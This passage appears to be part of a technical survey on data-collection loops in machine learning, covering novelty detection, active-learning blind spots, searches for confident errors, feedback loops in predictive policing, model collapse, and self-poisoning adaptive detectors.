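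This two-sided score can also miss unfamiliar inputs that are unlike the ones already collected. In the earlier example, if the 100 points around 6 are treated as unfamiliar, distances are measured from the two means, and λ is 1, then an input at 6 scores 6 − 0 = 6 and keeps its flag. An ordinary input at 0 scores 0 − 6 = −6, but an unfamiliar input at −5 gets the same score, 5 − 11 = −6. Doorenbos and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping λ small while the examples are too few for a stable estimate. They also argue that a given deployment tends to produce particular kinds of unfamiliar input, and their test images were of the same kinds as those that arrived during the rounds. The argument may well hold for a hospital scanner, but it is weaker for a taxi fleet that keeps entering new cities.

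Bai, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, improved the classifier and the detector together. Their deployment data mixed ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, noisy versions of them, and images of other things, such as textures. People labelled 1,000 images. Noisy photographs of the ten CIFAR-10 classes were added to the classifier's training data with their usual class labels, while images from outside those classes were used to train the detector to flag such inputs. This separation makes sense because images from outside the ten classes have no correct class label.

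After one round, accuracy on noisy photographs was 90.3%, compared with 75.1% for a classifier trained only on the original data. Accuracy on clean photographs hardly changed. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector let through 4.9% of the texture images, compared with 59.3% using the original classifier's softmax confidence. With only 100 labels, the detector let through 22.2%, provided that people labelled the images with the highest scores. When they instead labelled the 100 images closest to the detector's threshold, it let through 41.7%. Only 6 of those images were from outside the known classes, compared with 43 of the 100 highest-scoring images.

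At 1,000 labels, the choice of images mattered much less. Random selection gave 89.2% accuracy on noisy photographs and let through 9.5% of the textures. Selection by an energy score, a standard novelty measure computed from the classifier's outputs, did slightly worse on both, at 88.8% and 10.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having labels at all. However, more than half of the deployment data was unusual, so a random sample contained plenty of useful examples. A random sample from an ordinary road would not.

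## Which errors never raise a flag?

A collection loop can only learn from inputs that some trigger selects. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) borrow two terms from Donald Rumsfeld to describe the result. The loop tends to catch known unknowns, which are inputs on which the model is unsure and may well be wrong, and to miss unknown unknowns, on which the model is confident and wrong.

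In an example of an unknown unknown from Lakkaraju and colleagues, a model confidently labels a white dog a cat. The model's training photos included only black dogs and no black cats, so it could tell dogs from cats by colour alone. A trigger that relies on the model's uncertainty will miss white dogs however many appear, though a novelty detector that measures something else might flag them.

### A group that the learner never samples

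*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives a simple example in which more rounds of labelling never correct such errors. The data are points on a line, and the model is a single threshold that labels everything to its left negative and everything to its right positive.

| Group, from left to right | Share of the data | True label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Negative |
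| 2 | 5% | Positive |
| 3 | 5% | Left half negative, right half positive |
| 4 | 45% | Positive |

The learner starts with a few random labels, which may well all come from the two large groups. It puts its threshold midway between them, inside group 3, and queries the label of the nearest point. That point and every later one it queries are in group 3. The threshold settles in the middle of group 3 and misclassifies all of group 2, for an error of 5%. A threshold to the left of group 2 would misclassify only the negative half of group 3, for an error of 2.5%. The learner doesn't find this better threshold even with unlimited labels, because it is confident about group 2 and so never queries any points there.

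People still query near the boundary because it can take far fewer labels than random sampling. In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta considers points on a line that a single threshold can classify perfectly. Binary search can locate that threshold with about 20 labels as accurately as random sampling would with a million.

The failure depends on the starting sample missing group 2. The chance of missing it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, with 10 random labels and 0.6% with 100. A fleet starts with far more labels but can still miss groups that are much smaller.

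The learner in the example also keeps only one threshold. Dasgupta describes methods that instead keep every threshold that fits the labels about as well as the best one, and query any point that these thresholds label differently. After the first few labels, the plausible thresholds cover the whole gap between the two large groups, so some label group 2 one way and some the other, and the learner queries it. An ensemble is a rough version of this idea, but it works only if its members differ, and Young's eight networks all converged on the same answer.

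### What random labels change

The simplest way out is to choose some of the labels at random. If a share ε of the queries is random and the overlooked group makes up a share β of the data, the chance of still having no label from the group after n queries is

(1 − εβ)ⁿ.

If 5% of queries are random and a group makes up 5% of the data, the first label from that group arrives after 400 queries on average, and the chance of having at least one passes 95% at about 1,200. So the claim that the learner will never sample the group is false when even a small share of queries is random. For a group that makes up one in 100,000 examples, however, the average wait is 2 million queries.

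Sampling the group doesn't necessarily move the threshold. Most labels still come from around the old threshold, where half the points are negative, and the better threshold gets all of those negative points wrong. If every label counts equally, the better threshold fits the collected labels better only when more than 95% of them are random. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford) solves this by using importance weights to correct the sampling bias, so the learner approaches the best available threshold as labels accumulate. Deep networks are closer to a more flexible model, which could also label group 2 positive without losing accuracy in group 3, and might need only a few examples to do so.

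Jethava (2019), in *On weighted uncertainty sampling in active learning*, tested random choice on 22 datasets. Each run started from an unrepresentative sample of 100 labels, split evenly between the common class and the rare one, and added 900 more. On a dataset of forest cover types, always labelling the most uncertain points gave 55.4% accuracy, compared with 69.5% when all points were chosen at random. Choosing 5% of the points at random, about 45 labels, raised accuracy from 55.4% to 59.8%. Another method chose points with probability proportional to their uncertainty, adjusted so that every point had some chance of selection, and reached 69.4%.

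The forest data were an extreme case. On 15 of the 22 datasets, always choosing the most uncertain points beat random choice, usually by a small margin. But making 5% of the choices random did at least as well as making none random on 20 of the datasets, and lost by no more than 0.03 percentage points on the other two. A small share of random choices therefore seems to be a safeguard with little downside, at least for average accuracy.

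Dasgupta and Hsu's own remedy is to cluster the unlabelled points first and sample randomly within each cluster. Once a cluster turns out to have nearly all the same label, the method takes most of its remaining labels from other clusters. This finds group 2 because the sampling doesn't depend on the threshold. It saves labels only if the clusters roughly follow the classes, and it can waste them on noise. Suppose the minority class makes up 5% of one cluster and 50% of another, and dividing the second cluster further doesn't help. The method then takes ten times as many labels from the second cluster, even though splitting the first might have removed all of its errors. The models that Karamcheti and colleagues studied similarly wasted labels on questions they could not learn.

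### When the features discard the difference

Dasgupta and Hsu's argument concerns triggers based on a model's uncertainty. A novelty detector that measures distance might flag group 2 because it has no labelled points nearby. But such a detector usually measures distance between a network's internal features, which may not separate the groups. If the features of the cat-and-dog model record only colour, a white dog lies among the white cats. Researchers call this feature collapse. It also kept the detector from recognising dogs as novel in the experiment with aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

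Li and colleagues estimated how common this is in larger networks trained on ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar images from those of foreign ones, using the correct labels. Real detectors don't have those labels, so Li and colleagues treat the classifier's remaining error as a floor for every detector that uses the same features. On foreign images chosen to be hard, this error (one minus the AUROC) was still above 5% for the largest network, which had trained on images from across the internet. A non-linear classifier might get somewhat below this floor, but the floor fell only slowly as networks grew.

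More of the error came from irrelevant features masking useful ones that were present. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the useful directions were different for each set of foreign images, and directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others, so an engineer can't choose them without knowing what images the system will encounter.

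Softmax confidence and similar scores have the white-dog problem. Li and colleagues tested such scores on 14 ImageNet networks, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. On pictures of striped textures, they did about as well as guessing.

Li and colleagues' result on epistemic uncertainty is more worrying for a collection loop. As training data accumulate, the models that fit the data become more alike, so they disagree less, even about inputs unlike anything in the data. Li and colleagues trained the last layer of a network to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and tracked the uncertainty in its parameters. Novelty detection got worse as the training set grew, until it was about as poor as with a single model. Every round of a loop adds data, so a trigger based on disagreement may become less sensitive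 to inputs unrelated to the new labels. The experiment added more examples of the same three classes, though, and a loop that collects varied data could be less affected.

Li and colleagues tried the obvious fix of adding a class for "anything else". They trained a network to separate keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network recognised bottles and cans as foreign but often missed hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. Caldarella and colleagues had better results on new classes, perhaps because their training objects were more varied.

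### High likelihood does not mean familiar

A generative model, such as the normalizing flow in Waymo's experiment, assigns every input a probability density, or likelihood. Flagging inputs with low likelihood can miss unfamiliar images, because flows that worked on raw pixels often gave them higher densities than familiar ones. Li and colleagues list several groups that found this problem in generative models, including Nalisnick and colleagues in 2019.

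Part of the reason is that the densest point of a distribution can be a place where almost no data lie. Suppose familiar inputs have 1,000 independent features, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The log density of an input x is

constant − ½(x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀₀₀²).

For a familiar input, the sum of squares is close to 1,000, so its log density is about 500 below the maximum. An input with every feature exactly at its average has a sum of zero and the highest possible density. A detector that flags low density would accept this input, even though it looks nothing like the familiar inputs, whose features vary around their averages.

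A better model of the familiar data can make a worse detector. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and foreign values follow the same curve around 2. A detector that uses the correct density flags values far from 0 in either direction and gets an AUROC of about 0.86. One that flags only high values gets 0.92, though it is a very poor model of the familiar data. It does better because the foreign values happen to be high, which familiar data alone can't reveal.

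Li and colleagues conclude that the common methods don't test whether an input comes from a different distribution. Distance in feature space shows whether the network's features are unusual, and confidence shows whether the model can decide among the labels it knows. The criticism is fair, but it matters less to a fleet operator, who wants to find errors and useful training examples, than to someone who wants a general test for such inputs. Density found rare vehicles well in Waymo's experiment because it measures rarity, but it still doesn't flag the white dog.

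In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) prove that in some settings no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably. As an informal example, suppose every vehicle in the training data is between 3.5 and 5 metres long, and the detector is then given one that is 5.3 metres long. It may be an ordinary car of a size the sample missed, or something new. The training data can't show which, so the detector needs some assumption about where unfamiliar inputs lie. Fang and colleagues add that the conditions behind some of their impossibility results may not hold in practice.

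Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. Uniform learnability requires, roughly, that the same number of examples be enough for every case. If the number may depend on the case, several of the negative results become positive, but an engineer still wouldn't know in advance how many examples a particular case needs.

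### Paying people to find confident errors

Since neither doubt nor distance reliably flags errors, some researchers look for confident errors by other means. Attenberg and colleagues asked people to find them in two web page classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content, which helped advertisers avoid offensive pages. Random checks rarely find hateful pages that such a classifier labels harmless. If one page in 1,000 is hateful and the classifier misses 5% of those, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 pages to find one miss.

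Their system invited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong. Separate, trusted reviewers decided what each page really was. The first design didn't work well because workers sometimes waited hours to learn whether they had succeeded. Attenberg and colleagues then showed workers the classifier's answer immediately, but they mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier marked as hateful, since these were easier to find. In the final design, each task asked for one kind of error, and the payment grew with the classifier's confidence, up to 50 cents for an error made with complete certainty.

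For comparison, reviewers checked pages chosen at random from each level of the classifier's confidence. Sampling this way reveals more errors than a plain random sample.

| Classifier | Errors among sampled pages | Errors among submitted pages |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |

The comparison somewhat overstates the workers' advantage, because they could see the classifier's answer before submitting and drop pages it got right, and because the table leaves out the time they spent searching. The kind of error they found is more convincing evidence. A quarter of the errors they found were pages the classifier had called harmless with 100% confidence, while most errors in the sampled pages were near misses.

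The errors also had something in common. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model on some of the misclassified pages the workers had found, and it did well on the rest, which wouldn't happen if the errors were unrelated. The same model did poorly on errors from the sampled pages, so the workers had found a different kind of error. This is good evidence that confident errors form groups, and therefore that a few examples can help find more.

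This search works only if people can find or imagine the right inputs. It suits web pages, because anyone can look for them and recognise hate speech, but a worker can't easily find a pickup being towed backwards. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) starts workers off with simple rules that approximate how the model makes its confident predictions, and the workers then try to contradict those rules. For the white dog, the rule might be that every white animal is a cat. How well the method works depends on how closely the rules match the model.

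### Searching among the confident predictions

Lakkaraju and colleagues keep people for labelling and let an algorithm choose what they see. It starts from inputs that the model assigned to one important class with a confidence above 0.65, so it looks exactly where an uncertainty trigger would not. It divides them into groups with similar features and similar confidence, then spends a fixed budget of labels on the groups where errors turn up. It scores each group by

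average reward so far + √(2 ln N / n),

where N is the number of labels so far and n is the number from that group. The first term favours groups with many errors, and the second favours groups that people have hardly looked at. Leaving aside labelling costs, a group with 8 errors in 20 labels scores 0.40 + 0.56 = 0.96. One with no errors in 2 labels scores 0 + 1.76, so the next label comes from there. The full method also adjusts for groups running out of unlabelled inputs.

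They built the cat-and-dog model from their example and tested the search on it. The search labelled many white chihuahuas and brown dogs and soon chose fewer white cats, which the model mostly got right. It came closer to the best possible search than did choosing the least confident of the candidates or those farthest from the training data. The photographs farthest from the training data were not the best place to look for confident errors, which is a weakness of simple novelty scores.

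The method assumes that errors fall into groups, which the Beat the Machine results support, and that the available features distinguish those groups. If the features don't separate white dogs from white cats, the search does no better than random sampling. The experiments also allowed labels for 20% of the candidates, and no fleet could label that share of all its confident predictions.

A search that returns to successful groups can find the same error over and over. In tests by Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, an ideal version of it kept returning pictures of similar tabby cats near a cage. They therefore value a set of discovered errors by how well it covers the inputs:

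value = Σ confidence(x) × similarity(x, nearest discovered error),

where the sum runs over all the candidates. A second tabby adds almost nothing, while the first error in a new region adds a lot. On four datasets of text and images, their search scored 24–46% higher on this measure than the method of Lakkaraju and colleagues, which was not designed for it. On average it reached 61% of the score of a greedy search that knew every error in advance. The result still depends on the measure of similarity, which for the images was based on raw pixels.

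Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, reran the search on 1,000 random samples from each of the same four datasets. On all four, labelling the inputs on which the model was least confident scored higher than the search on Bansal and Weld's measure, the opposite of what Bansal and Weld had reported. Maurer and Bennette attribute their result to a flaw in the measure, because it rewards any error near confident predictions, even an error made with low confidence, and low-confidence predictions are wrong more often.

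They also object to counting every error above a fixed confidence. A model that is right 65% of the time when its confidence is 65% will still make 35 errors in 100 such predictions, and none of them is evidence of a fault. The errors that matter are in regions where the model errs more often than its confidence implies. Their version gives each discovered error a reward of ln(1/(1 − confidence)), which is 1.05 at a confidence of 65% and 4.6 at 99%, and in their tests it was better at finding overconfident errors than the earlier searches. The objection seems right, and it fits the idea of a blind spot as a kind of input on which the model *often* errs.

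Kothawade, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Active Data Discovery*, look for whole classes missing from the labelled data, whatever the model's confidence. Their search picks images unlike the labelled ones. When people identify a new class among these, it looks for more images of that class. Accuracy on the missing classes was about 10–15% higher than with the best competing method. But the search measures similarity using the features of the model it is meant to improve, so feature collapse can make the search miss a class, just as it can make a novelty detector miss one.

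### Writing the missing examples

All of these algorithms choose from inputs that somebody has already collected. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) create new inputs instead. They start from confident errors that a text classifier makes on labelled data. A person or a larger language model suggests why each error happened, then suggests a different cause that might produce other errors, and writes new labelled examples for both causes. Engineers retrain the classifier with these examples, which add 2% to the training set.

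The experiments covered three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether two sentences mean the same, and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. The classifiers were the small language model BERT and the larger Llama 2. Examples written by GPT-3.5 reduced confident errors by 22.4%, and examples written by people reduced them by 15.8%. Retraining on known errors with corrected labels reduced confident errors by only 7–11%. Accuracy on ordinary text changed by no more than about one percentage point. The 168 human participants cost $1,072, and GPT-3.5 cost $46.

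People did best at comparing sentences. With one of the attacks described below, their examples cut BERT's confident errors on that task by 56%. On the question task, some people misunderstood what to do, and confident errors rose by 5% in one setting. The method therefore depends on the writer understanding the task and on having some confident errors to start from.

The test also covered a narrow set of errors. To get enough confident errors, Lippmann and colleagues altered the texts with two automatic attacks, one that swaps words and one that changes letters, and counted errors on texts altered in the same ways. Errors that arise naturally in use may respond differently. After retraining, the classifier was also less confident in its remaining errors, so some of the improvement may come from errors that it still makes, but with confidence below the 0.65 threshold. A confidence trigger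 would be more likely to catch those errors.

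## Can the loop amplify its own mistakes?

A collection loop's output can affect its later training data in two ways. The system's earlier results can determine which inputs people label, even if people label them correctly. The system can also label some inputs itself, so that its errors enter the training data as if they were correct labels. Many loops do both. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment with rare vehicles, people labelled about 3% of the new tracks and a model labelled the rest.

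### Correct records, wrong conclusions

Predictive policing shows how the choice of where to collect data can, on its own, create a runaway feedback loop. Software forecasts where crime will occur, police patrol there, and the crimes they discover go back into the software. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn that holds red balls for region A and black balls for region B, in proportion to the crimes on record. Each day, one officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching region. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Every record is true, and on each patrol the officer discovers crime at that region's true rate.

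If the two rates are equal, an officer who picked a region at random each day would soon learn this, but the urn's estimate settles at a random value whose distribution depends on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour, A's final share of the patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. With 609 red and 379 black balls, the numbers of recorded incidents in two Oakland districts, A's share would settle close to the historical 62%, and further patrols would never correct it.

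Even a small difference in crime rates makes the outcome worse. If the rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, the officer ends up patrolling only B, because discoveries depend on patrols as well as on crime. With n_A and n_B balls in the urn and crime rates λ_A and λ_B, A's expected share of the new balls is

λ_A · n_A / (λ_A · n_A + λ_B · n_B),

when it should be λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B). From an even start, B gets 52.4% of the new balls. That raises B's share of the patrols, which raises its share of the next balls, and so on.

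Ensign and colleagues' correction is to discard records in proportion to patrols. If police go to A 90% of the time, they drop 90% of the crimes they discover there, and only 10% of those they discover in B. The chances of adding a ball are then

- for A: 0.9 × λ_A × 0.1 = 0.09 · λ_A
- for B: 0.1 × λ_B × 0.9 = 0.09 · λ_B

so new balls arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates. Importance weights do the same job without throwing records away.

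Ensign and colleagues used Oakland data to simulate patrols in two districts, the busiest and one chosen at random. The random district had only 7 recorded incidents against 609, but its estimated rate of drug use was 64% as high, so the busiest district should have received 61% of the patrols. The uncorrected urn sent every patrol to the busiest district, while the corrected one converged on the right share. They also simulated a year of the commercial program PredPol 300 times. Its forecasts fluctuated widely and did not settle at the true ratio, but filtering its input records brought them close without changing the program.

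Crimes that residents report also help, because they don't depend on where the police went, but they don't remove the problem. For the two busiest districts, the correct share for the first is 56.7%, but the urn formula gives 59.9% if reported and discovered crimes count equally.

For a fleet, labels correspond to patrols and model errors to crimes. A team that writes new triggers for the kinds of error it has already found will find more of them, and may conclude that these are the model's main weaknesses. A novelty detector has the opposite tendency, because it stops flagging inputs once they become familiar. The runaway effect is therefore mostly a danger for loops in which past discoveries guide the search. The correction can't help with inputs that have no chance of selection, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail if discoveries don't reflect the true rates, as when some kinds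 of crime are harder to notice.

A similar correction works for novelty detectors. In *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025), people label every flagged input and a random share p of the unflagged ones, and each unfamiliar input found in the unflagged sample counts 1/p times. Suppose labellers find 90 unfamiliar inputs among those flagged and 2 in a 10% sample of the rest. From the raw count, the detector appears to miss 2 of 92 unfamiliar inputs, or about 2%. With weighting, each of those 2 counts 10 times, so the estimate rises to 20 of 110, or about 18%.

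The system sets its threshold so that this estimate, plus a margin for sampling error, stays below a chosen limit such as 5%. It also retrains the novelty score on the unfamiliar inputs that people have identified. Yamada and colleagues prove that the limit holds for a variant that restarts its count after each retraining. The restart is needed because the new score has already learned from the old examples and would perform better on them than on new ones. The proof assumes that the kinds of unfamiliar input stay the same. When they change, the detector can exceed the limit until it adapts.

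### When the model writes the labels

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied the other kind of feedback. For example, a company might use a model to tag photographs. Some users write their own tags, others accept the model's, and the company later retrains the model on all the tagged photographs. Each round adds m examples with human labels and k with the model's. The photographs are always drawn at random from the same distribution, so the system has no influence over which ones are collected.

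In their example, the more accurate of two classifiers skews the data more. Two thirds of the female healthcare workers photographed are nurses and the rest are doctors, but nothing in a photograph shows which a woman is. The most accurate classifier tags them all as nurses and is right 67% of the time. If its tags make up half of the next training set, the share of nurses there rises from 67% to 83%. A classifier that tagged a random two thirds as nurses would be right only 56% of the time, but would leave the share unchanged.

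Their stability condition says how far such a bias can grow. Let δ be the most by which a newly trained model exaggerates a bias in its training data, and suppose the bias in the data has settled at B above its true level. Human labels add none, while the model's labels have a bias of B + δ, so

B = [k / (m + k)] × (B + δ), which gives B = δ · k / m.

The model's own bias is then B + δ, or

δ × (m + k) / m.

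Taori and Hashimoto prove that if δ does not increase as the dataset grows, the bias in any round is at most δ divided by the fraction of new examples that people label. This limit is 2δ if people label half of the new examples and 5δ if they label a fifth, and there is no limit if they label none.

The experiments used images, activities and text. Half of the images in the image set were of dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of images that the model called dogs had risen by 0.3 percentage points when the model supplied half of the new labels, and by 0.8 points when it supplied 80%. Accuracy improved over the same rounds because the dataset had grown tenfold, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

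The bias grew much more in a set of photographs of people doing things such as cooking. For activities in which about 70% of the people shown were women, the first model already predicted women 90% of the time. δ is therefore 20 points, and doubling it puts the limit above 100%, so the limit doesn't constrain the result. After 16 rounds, the model predicted women 95% of the time when half of the new labels came from the model, and 97% when 80% did. It also came to predict men more often for mostly male activities. The two changes would partly cancel in an overall count of men and women.

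For text, the language model GPT-2 wrote 80% of each round's new examples by completing sentences. When it sampled words according to their probabilities, the average number of quotation marks per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the predicted limit. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated δ from the first model alone, and it was not guaranteed to stay that low.

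A fleet's automatic labeller also usually picks the most probable answer. With people labelling 3% of the new tracks, the multiplier would be about 33. The formula assumes that they label a random share, whereas Jiang and colleagues sent them the rarest tracks. Sending people the inputs that are hardest for the model should make the loop more stable than the formula suggests. But the model then labels everything that no trigger flagged, including inputs it gets wrong with high confidence, and trains on those errors.

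### Replacing old data and adding to it

Whether such errors build up also depends on whether the old data is kept. In model collapse, models trained on earlier models' output get worse with each generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied this by training a series of small language models on short stories. Error on real stories rose from one generation to the next when each model's output replaced the previous training data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to the earlier data. The larger training set explains only part of this difference, because models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

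A linear model shows why. With replacement, every generation adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, the i-th generation's contribution shrinks as 1/i², so the total stays bounded (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65). *Position* (2025) describes the difference in terms of the share of real data, which drops to zero after one round of replacement but falls only gradually under accumulation. However, in an experiment with pictures of faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the error still rose slowly under accumulation and that the generated faces lost details such as glasses. This kind of loss matters for a fleet, which collects data to cover rare inputs.

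Accumulating data may also not help if the system has already discarded variables that matter. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, study systems that rank thousands of variables by relevance and keep only the best for the final model. If earlier models produced the labels, the ranking reflects those models' outputs and may drop a relevant variable. On a dataset of 71 samples with 4,088 gene measurements each, final models did worse even when the researchers trained them on the real labels, because the ranking had already removed the useful variables. Zhang and Chen show that accumulating data avoids this if the pooled labels still rank the relevant variables above the others; otherwise, more data only makes the wrong ranking more certain.

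Data selection and self-generated data can also worsen each other's effects. Engineers often filter synthetic data by comparing it with a trusted reference set. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows that this filtering speeds up model collapse if the reference set is small and one-sided, because the filter keeps data that resembles the set and discards rare kinds. A novelty detector that selects and labels its own reference examples runs a similar risk.

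### A detector that poisons its own memory

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) develops a theory of such detectors. The main detector it studies keeps a dictionary of inputs that it has judged unfamiliar. It gives a high novelty score to new inputs that are far from the familiar data and close to the dictionary. It then adds a fixed share of each batch, the inputs with the highest scores, to the dictionary, and nobody checks them.

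Unfamiliar inputs often arrive in bursts, so many batches contain none. The detector still adds its quota of inputs to the dictionary from those batches, but they are ordinary inputs from the edge of the familiar data. Other ordinary inputs near them then resemble the dictionary more and score higher, so the detector is more likely to add them next.

Call the share of wrong entries in the dictionary its impurity, ρ. Balachandran's measurements fit a simple rule for the chance that the next entry is wrong:

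q = a + b · ρ.

Here a is the chance of a wrong entry when the dictionary is clean, and b measures how strongly existing errors produce new ones. If a batch adds r entries and brings the dictionary to n, impurity changes on average by

(r / n) × (a + b · ρ − ρ).

It stops changing when a + bρ = ρ, that is, at

ρ = a / (1 − b).

With a = 0.045, impurity settles at 0.09 if b is 0.5 and at 0.9 if b is 0.95, so the same rate of fresh mistakes can leave the dictionary mostly right or mostly wrong, depending on the feedback. If b is 1 or more, every entry ends up wrong in the long run, however small a is. The reproduction number of an epidemic has a similar threshold at 1. The mathematics is the same as for Ensign and colleagues' urn, with right and wrong entries as the two colours.

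Balachandran tested the theory in 96 settings, which paired features from image, text and document models with various sources of unfamiliar inputs. Unfamiliar inputs made up 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the stream and arrived evenly or in bursts. In bursty streams with at most 10% unfamiliar inputs, impurity rose above 0.9, and the detector's AUROC averaged 0.163 lower than a frozen copy's. A repeat with new random seeds gave a gap of 0.114. With 1% unfamiliar inputs, the detector got worse in all 96 settings.

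It also ended up flagging almost nothing in these streams. An operator who watched only the flag rate would have seen false alarms disappear, but would not have seen that the detector was losing its ability to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

Over 4.3 million admissions, the straight line fits almost perfectly, with a = 0.048 and b = 0.947, but those figures average over very different streams. The next table gives Balachandran's measurements for each share of unfamiliar inputs and the impurity the formula predicts from them.

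| Unfamiliar share of the stream | a | b | Predicted impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Feedback causes most of the impurity when 10% of the data is unfamiliar, raising it from 0.17 to 0.74, but hardly any when 1% is. At 1%, the dictionary fills with errors because the detector has to add something from every batch, even when almost nothing in it is unfamiliar. "Self-poisoning" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the 1% case, which is also the one most like a fleet's ordinary traffic. Letting the detector add nothing would prevent most of these errors.

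The result also doesn't carry over directly to the published method that this detector imitates. *OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) chooses dictionary entries by comparing candidates with a fixed set of familiar examples, never with the dictionary itself, so existing errors can't cause new ones. Once the dictionary is full, a new entry has to be more unusual than the least unusual one already there, so real unfamiliar inputs can replace early mistakes. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and very different images as the unfamiliar data, *OODD* wrongly accepted 24.7% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 58.2% for the most similar earlier method.

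Other self-labelling systems have recovered from bad starts. In *Efficient Test-time Adaptation through Candidate Verification and Divergence Shifts* (2026), an image classifier stores examples of each class as it works. When every stored example began in the wrong class, the share in the right class still rose to 66% with one network and 73% with another. The classifier probably recovered because it began with useful knowledge of the classes that didn't depend on the stored examples.

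The medical detector that Doorenbos and colleagues updated without human labels also improved. It reconsiders all of its stored images in every round, so it can correct early mistakes, and it uses a threshold instead of a quota. But 10–20% of its incoming images were unfamiliar, and when unfamiliar inputs are rarer, a larger share of the flagged inputs are mistakes. A detector that flags every unfamiliar input and 5% of familiar ones would flag 24 of 100 inputs if 20 were unfamiliar, and 4 of those would be mistakes. If only one were unfamiliar, it would flag about 6, and 5 would be mistakes. Encouraging results from a clinic where a fifth of the images are unfamiliar are therefore weak evidence about how the method would perform on a road, where unfamiliar inputs are very rare.

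Balachandran also tested the reverse of the dictionary, a detector that adds the most ordinary-looking inputs to its *familiar* examples. Its AUROC fell by only 0.026. A collection loop matches neither design exactly, because it labels the most unusual inputs and then adds them to the familiar examples.

### Judging new entries against a frozen reserve

Balachandran's remedy is to keep the dictionary out of decisions about its own growth. The detector, named WARDEN, holds a reserve of familiar examples and a scoring rule that never change. For each candidate it computes

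p = (1 + number of reserve examples that score at least as high) / (1 + size of the reserve),

so a small p means that few familiar examples look so unusual. It converts this into a measure of evidence, e = 0.1 × p^(−0.9). To admit k inputs from a batch of K, it requires each of them to have an e of at least K / (0.1 × k). Even if the whole batch passed, every input would need an e of 10 and would have to be more unusual than about 99.4% of the reserve.

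This changes both terms of the rule for impurity. Errors in the dictionary no longer affect what enters it, so b drops to zero. The detector can also admit nothing, which keeps a low when the stream contains only familiar inputs. But it would never admit a single towed pickup in a batch of ordinary vehicles. With batches of 64 and a reserve of 1,500, e can't exceed about 72, so at least nine inputs have to pass together before any of them gets in.

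In the main experiments, impurity never rose above 0.111. WARDEN's AUROC matched the frozen detector's in every setting, but only because WARDEN ranks inputs by the frozen score. The clean dictionary, which gives WARDEN a second reason to flag an input, added essentially nothing. WARDEN splits its false-alarm allowance between the frozen score and the dictionary, and it typically caught about 11 percentage points fewer of the unfamiliar inputs than the frozen score did with the whole allowance.

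So the gate makes updating the detector safe but not useful, at least on these features. A team that wanted the most detections would do better not to update it. Balachandran reports this and claims no gain in detection.

A clean dictionary does not protect against unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones, either. In a simulated attack, an adversary moved the features of each unfamiliar input toward those of the nearest familiar example. The dictionary stayed clean at every attack strength, but the share of unfamiliar inputs that WARDEN detected fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

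### Two streams that look the same

Leaving a detector unchanged can also cause errors, because familiar inputs change over time. Balachandran set thresholds on training data to flag 10% of familiar inputs, but in use they flagged 19.4%. A detector without labels could try to reset its threshold using the inputs it receives, but an increase in high scores could mean either that familiar inputs have drifted or that unfamiliar ones have arrived.

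Balachandran proves that unfamiliar inputs and drift in familiar ones can be impossible to tell apart. Take 1,000 inputs and a threshold that used to flag 10% of familiar ones. In one case, 950 inputs are familiar and unchanged, so 95 of them score above the threshold. The other 50 are unfamiliar, and their scores are distributed like those of the 95. In the other case, all 1,000 inputs are familiar, but they have drifted so that 145 now score above the threshold. The scores are the same in both cases, so the detector has to behave the same way.

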